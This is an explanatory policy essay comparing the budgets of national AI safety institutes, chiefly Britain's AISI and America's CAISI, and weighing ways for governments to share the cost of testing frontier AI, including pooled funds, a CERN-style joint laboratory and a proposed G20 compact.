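CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about 3 cents per American, while AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year is more than a dollar per person in the UK. At current exchange rates, AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, though Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

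| Country | Body | Funding | What the money covers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | £60m a year (about $80m), plus £120m over an unstated period | The whole institute | Voluntary tests, research and grants |
| US | CAISI | $10m in fiscal 2026 | CAISI alone, out of $55m for AI work at its parent agency | Voluntary tests and standards |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years, announced in 2024 (about $7m a year) | The institute and its research grants | Mainly research |
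| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50m, announced in 2022 (about $38m) | Also earlier work on privacy technology | Research and testing |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m, announced in 2025 (about $20m) | Setting up and running the institute | Evaluating new capabilities and sharing information |
| EU | AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Also regulation and support for AI | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
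| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a government IT agency's budget | Not separate from the agency's other work | Guidance on testing |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The EU's office is a regulator, for example, so even an exact budget would not show how much it spends on testing.

American spending may rise. A bill in Congress would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it.

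CAISI has other problems besides money. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. Still, British taxpayers are paying to find faults in American products that people use worldwide, which looks a lot like the free-riding problem.

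### Four ways to share the work

The cheapest way for governments to share the cost is to use the same tools and methods. A network of public AI institutes, whose ten members include the UK, US, EU, Japan and Kenya, met in Seoul in July 2026. The network has completed its first shared guidance on testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Sharing methods costs little and needs no treaty, but it doesn't fund the tests themselves.

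Countries could also divide up the tests. If all ten members tested the same 15 models each year, they would run 150 tests. If two members tested each model and shared the results, 30 would be enough, and the second team could still catch the first team's mistakes. The UK already has an agreement to cooperate with the US, and the Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* describes one with Australia. But a country that gives up its own testers has to trust its partners to tell it about a dangerous flaw. The US government's request in September that developers withhold models from AISI shows how quickly such an arrangement could break down.

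A third option is a pooled fund. Governments could discourage free-riding by making their pledges depend on what others give. Tallinn did this with Lightcone Commons, offering $10 million if other donors gave the same amount. If Britain offered £10 million on the condition that other countries matched it, each country would have a reason to join, because its contribution would bring in some of Britain's money.

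The most ambitious option is a joint laboratory, for which the usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's founding convention bases each member's contribution on its average national income over three recent years and lets members cap what any one country pays. Each member has one vote, however much it contributes.

If the ten members of the testing network set up an AI safety laboratory costing £200 million a year and split the bill in proportion to national income, the UK would pay about 6%, or £12 million, a fifth of AISI's planned budget. The US would pay nearly half, more than 12 times what it gives CAISI. If the US refused to join, the UK's bill would rise to about £22 million, and the laboratory would have no special access to the leading American models.

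CERN is an imperfect precedent for other reasons too. Its members share the cost because no European country wanted to pay for its huge accelerators alone, whereas AISI already does useful work on £60 million a year. CERN also publishes its results and does no military work. A laboratory that studied how AI could help someone make a biological weapon would have to keep many of its findings secret, and its members might not trust one another with them. A joint laboratory would make more sense for something too expensive for one country, such as a very large secure computer for safety experiments.

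### Agreements without a budget

Researchers have made more progress than governments in agreeing on what to pay for. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out shared research priorities and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Chinese universities and companies as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. China does not belong to the testing network, so this is a rare list of priorities that both Chinese and American scientists helped to write.

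The priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it, safeguards that people can't easily strip out of downloadable models, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The consensus describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy document. Its contributors hope it will guide research funding, but it doesn't commit anyone to provide any. A funder could still use it to find problems that several countries care about and then look for partners.

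In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fees for those tests could pay for part of such a body.

The UK wants to go further when it leads the G20 in 2027. Prime minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

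The announcement includes no shared fund, and the money it mentions is for Britain's own testing and cyber defences. If other countries accept AISI's help without paying for it, the compact could increase the UK's share of the cost, and AISI's staff would have less time for their existing work.

The G20 can raise money when its members are worried enough. When Britain last hosted its leaders, in 2009, they pledged $1.1 trillion to help the world economy through the financial crisis. An AI safety fund could be much smaller. If the members shared £100 million a year in proportion to national income, the UK would pay about £4 million. But Burnham hopes to agree the compact at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, so a fund that depended on it would be unlikely to start paying for tests before 2028.
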